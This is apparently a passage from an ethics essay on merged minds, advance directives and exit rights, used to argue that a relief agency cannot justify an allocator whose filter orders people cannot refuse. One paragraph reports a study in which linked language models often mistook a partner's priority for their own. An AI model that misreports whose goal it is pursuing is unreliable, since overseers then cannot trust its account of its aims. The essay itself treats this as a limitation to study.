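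Members could also mistake one another's wishes for their own without anyone intending it. *Mine or Yours?* tested this with pairs of language models. A model correctly identified its partner's priority when it arrived in a signed text message, but when it came through a direct link between their memories, the model often mistook it for the priority it had been given itself, about half the time in one setting. People may be better at this than language models, but the result shows that asking a linked mind what it wants may not reveal whose wish it is reporting. And if the collective could rewrite its members' desires, including the desire to leave, they would have lost what Millidge calls sovereignty.

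Before merging, a person could leave an advance directive, for example an instruction to end the merger if it changed their core values. Suppose two people do this, and ten years later their merged mind has different values and is happy. Following the instructions would destroy a happy mind to bring back two people who might no longer exist, but ignoring them would make the safeguard worthless. Zohny and Savulescu conclude that advance directives are poorly suited to such cases.

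They also imagine a singular duo that turns back into its two original minds for a few hours each week. The polite Borg could offer regular breaks like this and use them to ask each person whether they wanted to return. That would be a much better safeguard, but it requires the original minds to be recoverable. In a narrow hivemind they are not, so the polite Borg cannot offer both complete merging and a lasting right to leave.

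### Why this doesn't excuse an allocator

Even if Danaher and Petersen are right that some people would do well to accept the polite Borg's offer, the relief agency couldn't use their argument to defend an allocator that nobody can refuse. An order to send filters to site 40 doesn't make people more intimate with each other or less selfish. The allocator might solve problems better, but people can cooperate on difficult problems and keep the right to refuse.

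Separateness also means that a decision can harm some people to benefit others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains that many people see a moral difference between maximising benefits within one life and across several. Someone may endure a painful operation now for better health later, but it is harder to justify making one person suffer because another will gain more. If sites 12 and 40 shared one mind, that mind would bear the loss and receive the gain from moving filters between them. In the real network, families near site 12 may drink dirty water so that more families near site 40 can drink clean water. That may be the right decision, but the agency owes the families near site 12 an explanation and a way to challenge it.

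Danaher and Petersen's point about slavery also counts against such an allocator. They think part of the tragedy of slavery is that slaves keep their sense of individuality but lose their freedom. A nurse who can't refuse the allocator's orders or leave the network is in a milder version of that position, because she still has her own aims but must act on someone else's. She may have agreed to this when she joined. In a completely merged mind, there might be nobody left who could withdraw that agreement, but the nurse can still say she wants to leave. If she has to stay, it is because the agency won't let her go.
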